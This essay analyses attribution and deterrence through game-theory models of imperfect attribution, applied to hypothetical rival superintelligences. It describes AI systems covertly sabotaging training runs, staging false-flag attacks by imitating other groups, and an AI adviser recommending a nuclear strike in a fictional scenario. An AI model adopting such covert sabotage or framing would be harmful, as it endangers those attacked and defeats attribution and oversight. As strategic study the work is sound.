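# Can covert and anonymous attacks be traced? Attribution and deterrence between superintelligences

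## Why does deterrence depend on knowing who attacked?

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the would-be attacker that it is not worthwhile. Attribution means establishing, with some degree of confidence, who is responsible for an attack. Many deterrent threats depend on attribution because a victim that does not know who attacked it does not know whom to retaliate against. In recent decades strategists have worried about this mainly in the case of computer intrusions, where culprits are hard to trace. It could matter much more between rival superintelligences, meaning AI systems far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, because they might disguise an attack as an accident, a natural event or someone else's work. They might also be far better than people at seeing through such disguises. Nobody has observed superintelligences deterring each other, so the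 available evidence comes from mathematical models, the record of states and existing AI systems, and applying it to superintelligence is extrapolation.

### Punishment and denial

A defender can deter an attack in two ways. Deterrence by denial means making the attack unlikely to succeed, as a bank vault does with theft. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to make the attacker suffer afterwards, as the law does with prison sentences. According to RAND's *Deterring Russia and Iran*, a military's ability to reinforce quickly signals denial, while extra strike forces signal punishment.

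A defender can block an attack without knowing who launched it, but has to identify the attacker to punish them. A vault door stops a burglar even if nobody ever identifies him, but the police have to find him before a court can send him to prison. The economist Thomas Schelling explained this difference in *The Diplomacy of Violence*. Direct force works against weeds and floods as well as armies, because it only has to overcome them. A threat to hurt works by influencing the other side's choices, so the target must have something to lose and must see that its own actions determine whether it gets hurt. Retaliation that hits whoever happens to be nearby gives nobody a reason to refrain from attacking.

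Cold War nuclear strategists could mostly assume they would know who had attacked. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It had to be affordable and safe in peacetime, survive the enemy's attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there and destroy targets that might be sheltered. Identifying the attacker is not on the list. Wohlstetter had one enemy in mind, the Soviet Union, and people can see where bombers and missiles come from. The question did arise, but only at the margins. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, searched the novels of the day for ways an accidental war might start. In one of them, Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, a bomb of unknown origin falls on Tel Aviv and helps to set off a world war.

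Half a century later William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defense, wrote in *Defending a New Domain* (2010) that "whereas a missile comes with a return address, a computer virus generally does not." Two years earlier a foreign intelligence agency had used an infected flash drive to get malicious code into classified US military networks. Lynn warned that identifying an attacker could take months, if it happened at all, and that a terrorist group might own nothing worth hitting even after investigators had found it. He concluded that deterrence in computer networks would have to rest more on denial than on retaliation. When he later unveiled the Pentagon's first cyberspace strategy, he repeated the line about the return address but added that the United States was getting much better at identifying attackers, though the process was still laborious (*Ambiguous Attacks*, Air & Space Forces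 Magazine).

### How sure does the victim have to be?

Investigators usually end up with a probability, and a threat can deter without certainty. How much certainty it takes follows from a short calculation. Let b be what the attacker gains from an attack and c what retaliation would cost it. Let p be the chance that it suffers retaliation if it attacks, and q the chance that it suffers retaliation anyway, though it is innocent. An attacker that goes ahead can expect b − p × c. One that holds back can expect −q × c. Holding back is the better choice when

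(p − q) × c > b.

Suppose an attack is worth 10 to the attacker and retaliation would make it lose 50. If an attacker suffers retaliation half the time (p = 0.5) and an innocent party suffers it 5% of the time (q = 0.05), then attacking adds (p − q) × 50 = 22.5 to the expected loss from retaliation. That is more than 10, so the threat deters. Now suppose the victim becomes quicker to retaliate, so that an innocent party suffers retaliation 35% of the time, while an attacker still suffers it half the time. Attacking now adds only 7.5 to the expected loss, which is less than the 10 gained. The attacker can expect a net loss of 15 if it attacks and 17.5 if it doesn't, so it does better by attacking.

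Denial lowers b, the attack's expected value. If better defences cut the attack's chance of success to one in five, b drops from 10 to 2, and even the jumpy victim's threat is enough to deter it. Lynn's advice holds up in this sense, because a defender can still lower b where p − q is small.

In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling points out that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it carries the assurance "And if you stop I won't." When q is high, that assurance is worth little. The q in the formula is easy to overlook because people tend to think of deterrence as making threats frightening. Schelling had already applied this idea to nuclear crises in his 1960 article. A government deciding whether to strike weighs the retaliation it would provoke against the war that may come if it waits. At the peak of a crisis, when war looks likely either way, the threat of retaliation is a much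 weaker deterrent.

Economists who study crime use the same condition, with fines in place of retaliation. The dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) credits a 1986 paper by Png with stressing that wrongful convictions reduce deterrence just as wrongful acquittals do. Wrongful acquittals lower the expected fine for committing a crime, while wrongful convictions raise the expected fine for obeying the law. For someone who cares only about average gains and losses, the two errors weaken deterrence equally. With c at 50, an increase of ten percentage points in either error rate reduces the deterrent by 5.

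When potential offenders are risk-averse, punishing the innocent weakens deterrence more than failing to punish the guilty. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) showed in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* that this is because a loss hurts more the less one has, so a fine hurts an innocent person more than a thief who has the loot to offset it. They also ran two laboratory experiments in which participants who knew the odds of each error chose whether to steal from one another. Both errors increased theft, but wrongful punishment increased it more, and the difference was about what ordinary risk aversion predicts. Because the game resembled petty theft, the results support the direction of the effect among people but are weak evidence of its size among states, and weaker still among machines.

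Lando (2006), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, challenged this argument by pointing out that a person who commits a crime still risks being convicted of somebody else's. That risk is part of both p and q, so it cancels in the subtraction. Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, defended the older view, but Lando's distinction seems right as far as it goes. Wrongful blame weakens deterrence when attacking adds little to the chance of being blamed, as with the victim in the second example above, who blames its usual suspect for every mishap, almost regardless of the evidence.

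The cancellation is also incomplete when the punishment is ruin, because a rival can be ruined only once. Suppose an attack brings ruinous retaliation half the time, and there is a separate 35% chance of being ruined for something another party did. An attacker's total risk of ruin is then 67.5%, against 35% for a rival that holds back. If ruin is a loss of 50, attacking adds an expected loss of 16.25. That still deters an attack worth 10, but the added loss would be 25 without the background risk, and the attack would be worthwhile if that risk rose above 60%.

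### Errors and steps

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models deterrence as a game between one defender and several possible attackers. Each attacker follows the condition above, with c set to 1. The paper distinguishes three attribution errors, all of which have happened in practice.

A detection failure occurs when the victim does not realize it was attacked. The Stuxnet worm made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant malfunction for more than a year, while the Iranians suspected faulty parts, incompetent engineering or domestic sabotage. Misidentification occurs when the victim notices the attack but blames the wrong party. In 1998 American investigators traced intrusions into military computers to Abu Dhabi and attributed them to Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in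 San Francisco and Israel. A false alarm occurs when the victim believes it was attacked but was not. Before the 2018 midterm elections, the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database, which was actually a simulated attack by hackers the Michigan Democratic Party had hired.

Detection failure and misidentification both lower p for the real attacker, and false alarms raise q. Misidentification also puts innocent parties at risk, but in the model of Baliga and colleagues this risk does not affect a potential attacker's incentives. Lando's reason applies here too, since a potential attacker cannot change its chance of being blamed for another's attack.

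After a mishap, the victim must establish whether it was an attack, what means the attacker used, who carried it out, and who ordered it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how a rival could spoil a large AI training run, the long computation that produces a new model, by using hackers to quietly degrade the training or insiders to tamper with the data. Training runs are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong, so if the new model is disappointing, investigators may never establish whether anyone attacked. If they find altered data, they have the means, and access records may then lead them to an employee. But those records will seldom show whether the employee acted alone, for a rival government, or for somebody who wanted the rival to take the blame. Lynn raised a similar difficulty about computer attacks that come through hijacked servers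 in neutral countries, where an investigator who traces the attack only as far as the server will blame the wrong state.

Small doubts at each step add up. If a victim has an 84% chance of getting each of the four steps right, given that it got the earlier ones right, it has about a 50% chance of getting all four right. If it retaliates only when it gets all four right, p is about 0.5, as in the worked example.

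### Four ways to hide

In a covert attack, the attacker intends to hide who did it, or that it happened at all. The makers of Stuxnet hid both the attack and their role in it.

The victim of an anonymous attack knows that it was attacked but not by whom. For example, if a bomb goes off in a country with several insurgent factions and none of them claims it, the government has several suspects but doesn't know which one is responsible.

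In a false-flag attack, the attacker plants evidence that implicates another party. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses to attack computers during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was a plausible scapegoat because it was already known for hacking Sony Pictures.

An attack is deniable if the attacker can disown it without anybody proving otherwise. For example, the soldiers who entered Ukraine in March 2014 wore no insignia, and Russia at first denied involvement. Deniability can protect an attacker even when the victim's government has few private doubts about who is responsible, because that government may still need to persuade allies or its own public before it retaliates. If it cannot, p falls much as it would if the government were unsure.

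### Rival superintelligences, and a victim that survives

Rival superintelligences here are two or more superintelligent systems that can harm each other and have conflicting aims, whether states run them or they act for themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues, who write about states, expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, and they think this prospect could deter the attempt. The threat is closer to denial than to punishment because sabotage takes away the gain itself, but the sabotaged state still has to work out who did it. They count it as an advantage that some of these attacks leave few overt signs. They also want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack and escalates. That might be enough with two rivals, but if there are four, knowing that all of them were ready to attack doesn't tell the victim which one did.

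For superintelligences that act on their own behalf, the condition holds only if they compare outcomes and have something to lose, such as hardware, copies of themselves or progress towards their goals. Schelling remarked that a threat of pure damage does not work on an unmanned vehicle. If a system has nothing that retaliation could damage, like Lynn's terrorist group without assets, c is zero and even perfect attribution would not deter it. Nobody knows what a superintelligence would value, so we can only assume that it meets both requirements.

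The formula also assumes that the victim survives the attack and can still investigate and strike back. Wohlstetter insisted that deterring an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it. He was answering a journalist who thought that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Even if the ten bombers stood at ten separate bases in heavily protected shelters, Wohlstetter put the chance of any one of them surviving at about one in a million. The victim's chance of surviving is therefore a factor in p. In the earlier example of an attack worth 10, suppose that a surviving victim would punish the attacker half the time, but has only a 40% chance of surviving in a state to do so. Then p is 0.2 and, with q at 0.05, the product is 7.5, which is less than the 10 the attack is worth. The threat fails even though the investigators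 are as good as before.

Weapons that can survive an attack also give their owner time to check where an explosion came from. Schelling argued in 1960 that a force that must launch within fifteen minutes or be lost makes its owner choose between starting a war over a false alarm and risking the loss of the force. He was thinking of minutes, but the investigations that Lynn described could take months, and the victim has to keep its evidence, investigators and means of retaliation intact throughout. Between superintelligences, the investigator might well be the system under attack, in which case sabotage that left it running but slightly less capable would make it worse at finding the saboteur.

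## How does doubt about the attacker change everyone's incentives?

The condition (p − q) × c > b treats the chances of retaliation as fixed. In practice, the victim decides whom to punish based on the evidence and what it already believed about each rival, and the rivals plan their attacks with that in mind. Baliga and colleagues analyzed this situation with several possible attackers and found that when one rival becomes more aggressive, the others attack more too, and that some improvements in forensics lead to more attacks.

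### The model

The game has one defender and n possible attackers. With probability γ, one attacker, chosen uniformly at random, gets an opportunity to attack, for example by finding a flaw in the defender's network. Only this attacker knows x, the value to it of a successful attack, and it decides whether to attack. This value is measured relative to the harm that retaliation would do to the attacker, so x = 0.3 means that a successful attack would gain it 30% as much as retaliation would lose it.

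The defender sees only a signal, which stands for all the evidence its investigators have, such as the systems that malfunctioned, the servers that sent the traffic and the style of any malicious code. If the signal is "business as usual", the defender never retaliates. After any other signal, it may retaliate against one suspect, several or none. Punishing the guilty party gives the defender a benefit y, whose size only the defender knows. Punishing an innocent party gives it y − 1, which is always a loss because y is less than 1.

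Let πᵢ(s) be the probability of signal s if attacker i attacked, and π₀(s) its probability if nobody did. Let aᵢ be the chance that attacker i attacks when it gets an opportunity. The defender's posterior for i, meaning the probability of i's guilt given the signal, follows from Bayes' rule:

posterior for i = (γ/n) × aᵢ × πᵢ(s) / P(s).

The numerator is the probability that i got an opportunity, took it and left this evidence behind. P(s) is the total probability of this evidence, whoever caused it:

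P(s) = (γ/n) × Σⱼ aⱼ πⱼ(s) + [1 − (γ/n) × Σⱼ aⱼ] × π₀(s).

The first term covers attacks by all the suspects, and the second covers false alarms. A suspect's posterior therefore depends on both forensics (the π terms) and how often the defender expects each rival to attack (the a terms). Better laboratories improve only the π terms.

The defender retaliates against i when

yᵢ > 1 − posterior for i,

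that is, when the benefit of punishing i exceeds the probability that i is innocent. A defender with y = 0.25 has to be more than 75% sure. An attacker with an opportunity attacks when

xᵢ > Σₛ [πᵢ(s) − π₀(s)] × rᵢ(s),

where rᵢ(s) is the chance that the defender retaliates against i after signal s. The right-hand side is the extra risk of retaliation that attacking brings. It is the p − q of the basic condition, added up signal by signal. The game is in equilibrium when nobody could do better by changing their own rule while the others keep theirs.

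### Hiding behind a more aggressive rival

Suppose that a certain piece of malicious code appears in 60% of B's attacks and 20% of A's, and never appears without an attack. If A and B attack equally often, a defender that finds the code will think B is 75% likely to be guilty. If A starts attacking three times as often, that probability falls to 50%, because more of the attacks that contain the code are A's. A defender that retaliates only when it is at least 60% sure would have punished B before but no longer will. B's risk of retaliation for each attack therefore falls from 60% to zero, even though its methods haven't changed, and attacks that used to be too risky for it are now worthwhile.

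Economists call this strategic complementarity, meaning that the more one party does something, the stronger the others' incentive to do it too. The attackers in this model have no stake in each other's success, so the effect comes only from how the defender divides its suspicion. Baliga and colleagues prove that it holds generally. If one attacker gains more from attacking, every attacker attacks at least as often as before. If the defender becomes more willing to retaliate, none of them attacks more often. With perfect attribution the effect disappears, because each attacker faces retaliation exactly when it has attacked, and deterrence becomes a set of separate two-party relationships.

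The effect also narrows the differences between rivals. When the evidence is equally good against everyone, an inherently aggressive attacker attacks more often than a mild one, but it holds out for bigger gains than the mild one would, because it is more suspect. If the defender assumed that the aggressive rival was behind everything, the mild one could attack without being punished. "Focusing your attention on the most likely culprits could be a big mistake," Wolitzky told MIT News. The American cyber strategy of 2018, which concentrated on Russia and China, runs this risk.

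Baliga and colleagues prove that their game has only one equilibrium, so attackers encouraging one another cannot create separate equilibria with low and high attack rates. Models of crime waves often do have more than one equilibrium. More crime overstretches the police, which makes crime safer, so the same town can settle at a low crime rate or a high one. To see why this can't happen in the game, suppose there were two equilibria, and pick the attacker whose attack rate is higher in the second by the largest proportion. It has become more aggressive relative to everyone else, so it is at least as suspect after every signal and faces at least as much retaliation. It therefore has no reason to attack more often in the second equilibrium, which contradicts the assumption that it does.

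Suspicion is not spread thinner when everyone offends more, as police time is. If all the attackers double their attack rates, each becomes slightly more suspect, because false alarms now make up a smaller share of the evidence. In this model, an outbreak of attacks therefore needs a cause such as larger gains or poorer evidence, and the rivals' expectation of an outbreak is not enough to start one.

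### Better evidence that always helps

Baliga and colleagues test whether better attribution strengthens deterrence by holding attack rates fixed and examining how the new evidence changes the extra risk of retaliation each attacker takes on by attacking. If that risk falls for no attacker, no attack rate rises. If it rises for any attacker, complementarity helps the defender, because each attacker that holds back leaves the others more exposed to retaliation.

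Detecting previously missed attacks always helps the defender if the new evidence never leads to retaliation against the wrong party. For instance, if Stuxnet had contained some technical feature unique to American operations, Iran would have gained by learning to look for it. Reducing false alarms also always helps, because the remaining alarms are more believable and an innocent party has less to fear.

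Better detection is also safe when it leaves the culprits just as hard to tell apart, as with a sensor that catches a larger share of everyone's attacks. The posterior probability that a suspect attacked then depends on the detection and false-alarm rates only through their ratio, so doubling the detection rate raises it as much as halving the false-alarm rate.

The remaining safe improvement is for the defender to stop detecting attacks that leave evidence too weak to get the real attackers punished. In 1998, American investigators mistook attacks by three teenagers for Iraqi ones. After such a mistake, the United States might hesitate to respond to a real Iraqi attack that looked similar. If it could not detect the teenagers' attacks, evidence against Iraq would be more convincing, and the teenagers would be no bolder because they were not facing retaliation anyway.

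### Two improvements that can backfire

Deterrence can suffer when a defender notices more attacks but has trouble identifying who carried out the additional ones. Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. It is equally likely that Israel has an opportunity, that Saudi Arabia has one, or that neither does. Iran then sees nothing unusual, evidence that looks Israeli or evidence that looks Saudi, with these probabilities:

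| What happened | Nothing unusual | Looks Israeli | Looks Saudi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacked | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Saudi Arabia attacked | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Israel attacked, old detection | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israel attacked, new detection | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

An attack is worth 1 to Israel with probability 4/5; otherwise it is worth 1/2. An attack is equally likely to be worth 1 or 1/4 to Saudi Arabia. Iran's y is 1/4, so it retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked.

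With the old detection, Saudi-looking evidence is conclusive, and Israeli-looking evidence implies a 16/21 (76%) chance that Israel is guilty. Iran retaliates in both cases. An Israeli attack carries a 2/3 risk of retaliation, which deters Israel when the attack is worth only 1/2. A Saudi attack has a 1/3 chance of looking Saudi and drawing retaliation against Saudi Arabia, which deters an attack worth 1/4. Israel attacks at 4/5 of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 1/2.

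With the new detection, Iran detects every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now look Saudi. At the old attack rates, an attack that looks Saudi has only a 38% chance of being Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia then attacks whenever it can. More of the attacks that look Israeli are now Saudi, so the chance that Israel is behind one falls to 62%. Iran stops retaliating against Israel too, and Israel attacks whenever it can. That raises the chance that Israel is behind an Israeli-looking attack to 67%, which is still too low for Iran to retaliate, and both countries keep attacking whenever they can. The overall chance of an attack rises from 43% to 67%, although Iran now misses fewer attacks than before.

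Iran starts barely above its threshold, at 76% against 75%, so a modest change in the evidence has a large effect. The example proves that better detection can backfire, but does not show how often it would.

The other danger is refining evidence that is already strong enough to cause retaliation. In this example, the only possible attacker, which Baliga and colleagues call North Korea, always has an opportunity to attack. An attack from North Korean servers triggers an American alarm with probability 3/4, and if there is no attack, a false alarm occurs with probability 1/4. An attack is worth 1/3 to North Korea. The American y is 1/2, so the United States needs to be 50% sure that North Korea attacked before it will retaliate.

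In equilibrium, North Korea attacks with probability 1/4. If it attacked less often, the United States would attribute alarms to chance and never retaliate. If it attacked more often, the United States would retaliate after every alarm. At 1/4, an alarm means an attack is 50% likely, and the United States is indifferent between retaliating and not. It retaliates after 2/3 of alarms, so attacking raises North Korea's risk of retaliation by (3/4 − 1/4) × 2/3 = 1/3, which just offsets its gain from attacking.

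American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. They find it in 1/4 of attacks, while another 1/2 set off the ordinary alarm and 1/4 still escape notice. The United States has strictly better information than before, since it could ignore the snippet and have the same evidence it had earlier. When it finds the snippet, it always retaliates. But an alarm without the snippet is now less convincing, because a real attack might well have contained it. At the old attack rate, an attack is only 40% likely after such an alarm, and the United States would not retaliate. If only the snippet triggers retaliation, North Korea faces a 1/4 risk of it, which is less than the 1/3 it gains by attacking, so it attacks more. Its attack rate rises to 1/3, at which point an attack is again 50% likely after an alarm without the snippet. The United States ends up worse off whenever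 being attacked harms it more than half as much as a mistaken retaliation would.

The effect reverses if the snippet becomes easy enough to find. Suppose analysts notice 3/4 of attacks. They find the snippet in a share t of all attacks and get only the ordinary alarm in the others they notice. While t is below 1/3, North Korea's attack rate is 1/(4 × (1 − t)), which rises from 25% towards 37.5% as the analysts improve. Once t passes 1/3, the risk that analysts will find the snippet is enough by itself to make attacking a net loss, and the attack rate drops to zero. In this example, forensics that sometimes produce proof deter less than forensics that never do, and forensics that produce it in more than a third of attacks deter most. Superintelligent investigators might move through the range below 1/3 quickly or stay in it, depending on how fast their rivals learned to remove the traces.

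*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) describes the same effect as splitting one alarm into "probable attack" and "certain attack". The defender becomes less willing to retaliate after a merely probable attack, and attacks increase until it is willing again. Baliga and colleagues conclude that seeking near-certainty is usually a mistake, because a defender that is almost sure who attacked already retaliates almost every time. Further proof therefore adds little, and failing to find it weakens the investigators' case.

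### Who gets the blame in a false flag?

Baliga and colleagues extend the model by letting one attacker imitate the others. Other things being equal, this attacker more often imitates a rival that is more aggressive, easier to imitate, easier to detect and easier to identify. The first two are unsurprising. Russian hackers have borrowed Iranian tools, according to the US National Security Agency, and Iran had a reputation for hacking. Imitation may also be getting easier. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had AI agents imitate five known hacker groups. In the trials that ended in a serious break-in, 55–80% of the agents' techniques matched the groups' documented habits.

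A rival that investigators can easily detect and identify makes a good disguise. When such a rival attacks, the evidence usually implicates it and seldom anyone else, so investigators who find its signature have a ready explanation and little reason to suspect an imitator. Among superintelligences, the best party to frame might be an open and well-understood one whose methods everybody could recognise.

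The defender may know this and hesitate. American experts suspected the Chinese government of the Titan Rain break-ins into military networks in the early 2000s, but the United States did not retaliate. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga attributed this to doubt about who was responsible, since the attackers could have been Chinese civilians or another country posing as China. A reputation for aggression can thus protect a country that did attack, because it can plausibly blame an impersonator.

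This extension assumes that only one attacker can imitate others. Baliga and colleagues point out that if several could, there would be more than one equilibrium, because imitators do best when they all frame the same party. The defender would expect false flags in that party's name, but the model does not determine which party it would be. Superintelligences could presumably all imitate each other, so the result that there is only one equilibrium may not apply to them.

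### Weaker weapons and binding promises

In the model, giving the defender a milder way to retaliate can lead to more attacks, though giving it a more destructive one never does. Suppose its existing weapon takes 1 from the target and gives the defender 0.4, minus 1 if the target is innocent. The defender uses it when it is more than 60% sure. Now add a weapon that takes only 0.2 from the target and gives the defender 0.3, minus 0.4 if the target is innocent. The defender will use this milder weapon whenever it is between 25% and 83% sure. A suspect it is 40% sure about now loses 0.2 instead of nothing, but a suspect it is 70% sure about loses 0.2 instead of 1. If most attacks leave the defender about 70% sure, the new option weakens deterrence, and the defender would do better to give it up in advance.

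A more destructive weapon may also deter fewer attacks than its owner hopes. In a simple game that Acemoglu and Wolitzky discuss, with one attacker and payoffs known to both sides, harsher punishment doesn't reduce attacks at all, because the defender retaliates less often. North Korea's attack rate of 1/4 in the example above depends on what the United States gains from retaliating and on the quality of its evidence, not on how much retaliation would hurt North Korea. In the full model, where payoffs vary and each side knows only its own, harsher punishment can reduce both attacks and retaliation.

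Many of these problems arise because the defender chooses its response after the attack, when it is too late to deter it. Baliga and colleagues therefore ask what would change if the defender could commit in advance to a rule for retaliating. They prove that no attacker would attack more often than without such a rule, and that each would face at least as much retaliation after at least one signal. The snippet also couldn't leave such a defender worse off, since the defender could commit to treating all alarms alike.

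The best rule can call for more retaliation after strong evidence and less after weak evidence. In their example, a single attacker gets an opportunity half the time, and an attack is equally likely to be worth 1/4 or 1 to it. Weak evidence turns up 1/3 of the time whether or not there was an attack. Strong evidence turns up 1/2 of the time after an attack and 1/6 of the time otherwise. Without a binding rule, the defender retaliates half the time after either kind of evidence, and the attacker uses every opportunity. With the best binding rule, the defender ignores weak evidence and retaliates 3/4 of the time after strong evidence. Attacking then raises the chance of retaliation by (1/2 − 1/6) × 3/4 = 1/4, which is just enough to deter the attacker when an attack is worth 1/4, so it uses only half its opportunities.

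In this example, punishing on the weak evidence deterred nobody, because an innocent party was as likely to trigger it as a guilty one. Weak evidence is also more likely to be a false alarm once the attacker holds back more. But the defender sometimes has to retaliate after strong evidence at an expected loss, so it needs to bind itself. Baliga and colleagues add that a binding rule should be toughest on the rivals it can deter most easily, meaning those whose attacks are easy to trace or that are close to undecided about attacking. These may well not be the most aggressive rivals. A binding rule also partly undoes the complementarity. When one rival becomes more aggressive, the defender may find it worthwhile to get tougher on the others too, to stop them from using that rival as cover.

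### Telling rivals how hard you can hit

How well a threat deters also depends on what rivals believe about the defender's strength. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models a defender that can say how strongly it can retaliate but cannot prove it. Proof is difficult because cyber weapons usually exploit a flaw that nobody else knows about, and demonstrating a weapon reveals the flaw. The model has a single attacker, and the defender is unsure whether an attack took place.

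*Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, proves that a defender will never be fully truthful. If rivals believed its announcements, a weak defender would gain by claiming to be strong, or in some cases a strong one by claiming to be weak. But announcements can be partly informative. In the equilibrium this version studies, a strong defender always claims to be strong and a weak one sometimes bluffs.

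In one numerical example, such announcements reduce the chance of an attack from 77.2% to 71.5%, compared with an equilibrium in which rivals ignore them. The defender's average payoff improves from −0.36 to −0.298, on a scale where an unpunished attack counts as −1. Surprisingly, the reduction comes from admissions of weakness. After one, the chance of an attack is about 41%, because a defender that admits weakness in this equilibrium retaliates only when it has evidence of an attack. After a claim of strength it is about 87%, because that defender retaliates whatever the evidence, and a rival that expects retaliation anyway has little reason to hold back. Admitting weakness therefore deters better for the reason Schelling gave, which is that a rival must expect to be safe if it holds back.

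In another example, announcements nearly triple the chance of an attack, from 26.0% to 72.9%, but the defender's payoff rises slightly, from −0.260 to −0.249. When attacks are common, the defender makes fewer mistaken retaliations, and the additional attacks come mostly when the defender is strong and benefits most from hitting back. Welburn and colleagues therefore ask whether deterrence should always be the goal. But their example assumes that correct retaliation makes up for 70% to 90% of the damage. That may be reasonable for an intrusion that the defender can interrupt, but an attack that destroyed a superintelligence's hardware or altered its goals would leave little to recover.

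Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, show how a binding promise could let a state announce its resolve, or willingness to fight, at lower cost. In their model, the state knows who the challenger is. Before it learns how much it will care about a future dispute, it commits to a rule linking its resolve to visible, costly actions, such as raising the alert level of its forces. It remains free to fight or back down. Normally these actions must be costly enough that an irresolute state wouldn't copy them, but under the rule they only have to be distinguishable, so the state can use the least costly ones.

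Sawada and colleagues suggest using laws and automated systems to make such a rule binding. A superintelligence might be able to bind itself through its own software more firmly than a government can through law. But its rivals would need to be able to check that it was running the software they had inspected.

### Would the assumptions hold for superintelligences?

Both backfiring examples depend on attackers knowing how good the defender's evidence is. If North Korea had never heard about the snippet, it would have kept attacking at the old rate, and the United States would have retaliated more accurately. Baliga and colleagues consider complete ignorance unrealistic and expect the same effects when attackers have a rough idea of how good the evidence is. A superintelligence might find it easier than a government to hide an advance in forensics, since it could make the discovery internally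 without telling anyone. Secrecy would prevent the backfire, but the advance also couldn't deter rivals who didn't know about it.

The defender has to know the π terms, the probabilities that each rival's attacks leave each kind of evidence. Investigators learn these from past cases. If a superintelligence invents a new method of attack, there are no past cases, so the defender might put badly wrong numbers into Bayes' rule. The four guarantees and the exact equilibrium rates all depend on these numbers being right, but complementarity only requires the defender to shift its suspicion towards rivals that have become more aggressive, which even a poorly informed defender would probably do.

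The assumption that only one rival attacks at a time matters more for complementarity. Suspicion of A reduces suspicion of B only if an attack by A makes an attack by B less likely to explain the evidence. Baliga and colleagues defend the assumption because independent opportunities almost never arise at the same instant. They add that the model still works for simultaneous attacks if the damage is additive and the evidence about each attack is separate. But slow sabotage of a training run could last for months, and several rivals might do it at once, leaving their traces mixed together in the same disappointing results. A rival could also wait for another's attack and use it to hide its own. The defender would then have to judge which combination of rivals was responsible, and neither the uniqueness proof nor the four guarantees cover that case.

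Attackers may still have reasons to keep their operations simple. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a defender that connects signals from across its systems, which makes attacks on many targets at once less successful but doesn't change the success rate of attacks on a single target. The better the defender gets at connecting signals, the less attackers gain from complex operations compared with simple ones. Simple attacks on one target are closer to what Baliga and colleagues describe, though different rivals could still carry them out at the same time.

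In their model, the defender also always survives. A defender that might not survive is less likely to retaliate, as Wohlstetter stressed, and this limits what better evidence can achieve. If Iran had only a 70% chance of surviving an Israeli attack in a state to retaliate, even perfect evidence could not raise Israel's risk of retaliation above 70%. That would deter an attack worth 0.5 but not one worth 0.8. Survival would also distort the evidence, because if victims are least likely to survive the strongest rival's attacks, a victim that survives has some reason to suspect a weaker rival.

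Rival superintelligences would probably be attackers and defenders at once, whereas the model keeps the two roles apart. Baliga and colleagues sketch what might happen if the roles were combined. If B attacks A and A wrongly retaliates against C, then C may strike back at A and spread the conflict. But if C cannot tell who hit it, it may do nothing, in which case poor attribution stops the escalation.

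Finally, Baliga and colleagues assume that the defender wants to retaliate once it knows who is guilty. They suggest three possible reasons: retaliation may interrupt an attack in progress, it may build a reputation that prevents later attacks, and people may want revenge. Acemoglu and Wolitzky make the same assumption and acknowledge that it avoids the central worry of Cold War deterrence, whether anyone would really carry out a nuclear threat. A superintelligence might not want revenge, and after a decisive attack there might be nothing left to interrupt and no later attacks for a reputation to prevent. If y were negative, a defender that could not commit in advance would never retaliate, any attack with a positive payoff would go ahead, and none of the improvements in evidence would make any difference. A defender that could commit might still deter attacks by promising to retaliate at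 a loss, provided that preventing attacks was worth more to it than what it would occasionally lose by keeping its word.

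## Does it matter how many superintelligences there are?

When only two parties are capable of a certain attack, the victim knows without any forensics that the other is responsible. Wohlstetter could take this for granted. In the terms of Baliga and colleagues, a victim with one possible attacker can miss attacks and raise false alarms, but it cannot blame the wrong rival. If a third party is also capable of the attack, the victim can blame the wrong one, and the third party may exploit this confusion to start a war between the other two.

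### How elimination fails with only two

Suppose there are only two superintelligences, A and B, and a cooling failure wrecks some of A's hardware. B is the only possible attacker, but cooling systems also fail by themselves. If the yearly chance of such a failure is 2% from sabotage by B and 6% from ordinary faults, the probability that B caused it is 2/(2 + 6) = 25%. If A's engineers can identify five-sixths of ordinary faults, the probability that B caused a failure they can't explain is 2/(2 + 1) = 67%. With a single rival, A may therefore learn more by studying its own machinery than by studying B.

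Natural events can also be mistaken for attacks. In May 1967 a solar storm disrupted American early-warning radars, and the Air Force at first suspected Soviet jamming. Accidents can start a conflict even when each side correctly identifies the other. James Johnson (2022), in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, imagines a Taiwanese patrol boat colliding with a Chinese robotic vessel and sinking it. Amid a flood of disinformation, American and Chinese AI advisers each interpret the other side's precautions as preparations for an attack. Within an hour and a half, the American system recommends a limited nuclear strike. This fictional scenario illustrates how a side can know who its opponent is and still misjudge what that opponent intends.

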